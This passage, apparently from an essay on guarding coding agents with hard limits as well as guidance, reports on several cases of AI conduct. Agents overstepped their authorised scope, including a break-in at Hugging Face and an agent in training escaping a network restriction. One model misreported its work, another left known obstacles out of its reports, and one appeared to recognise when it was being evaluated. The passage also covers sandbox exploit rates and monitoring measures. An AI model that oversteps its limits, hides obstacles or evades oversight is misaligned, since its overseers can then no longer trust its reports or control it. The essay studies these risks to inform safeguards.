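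A better model could lower q enough that guidance and a classifier suffice for more tasks. The benchmark of overeager actions gives some support to this. Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs with the worst-performing model and 11.8% with the best, which is still more than one run in ten.

Newer models may do much better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

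That 0% comes from a single test by the company that sells the model. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a simulation, where GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

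GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company has to balance keeping a model within its limits against avoiding lazy behaviour when it meets obstacles. The same persistence can lead a coding agent to try another approach after a failed test, which is its job, or to look for another access token after a failed login, which is overstepping.

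The benchmark compares different models, but one company's models can also get worse from one release to the next, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The published accounts give no rates, so the decline may have been small. OpenAI also found the problem before release, which is evidence that its checks can catch such a regression. But a developer who relies on guidance has to trust that every later release will pass such checks.

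OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Codex among the products that offer it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the models, called the system card, which describes them as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agentic work, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

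The general result suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope about as well as GPT-6 Astra, though the quoted passages give no separate figure for scope. The omissions are a problem for guidance, because a user who isn't told about an obstacle can't ask how the agent got past it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully in tests, a low rate of overstepping there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work.

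OpenAI has relied on hard limits as well as better behaviour. In September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Before expanding internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These precautions are for a laboratory's most powerful systems, and a developer tidying up a small project needs much less.

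A better model is still a good reason to drop approval prompts and loosen written rules where mistakes are easy to repair, but it is a weaker reason to hand over a credential that could be used to do irreversible harm. A low attempt rate may not hold after the model is updated, whereas an agent without the credential still won't have it. In the example above, with an attempt rate of 0.1%, withholding the credential takes more time than it saves on average if the potential loss is 200 hours. If the potential loss is 2,000 hours, it still saves time overall after 17 runs.

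Better models also make some hard limits harder to maintain. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate outside evaluation, no model broke into a fully protected target. A sandbox with known, unpatched flaws may therefore offer less protection with each new model, but a model that exploits those flaws still can't use a credential that isn't on the machine.
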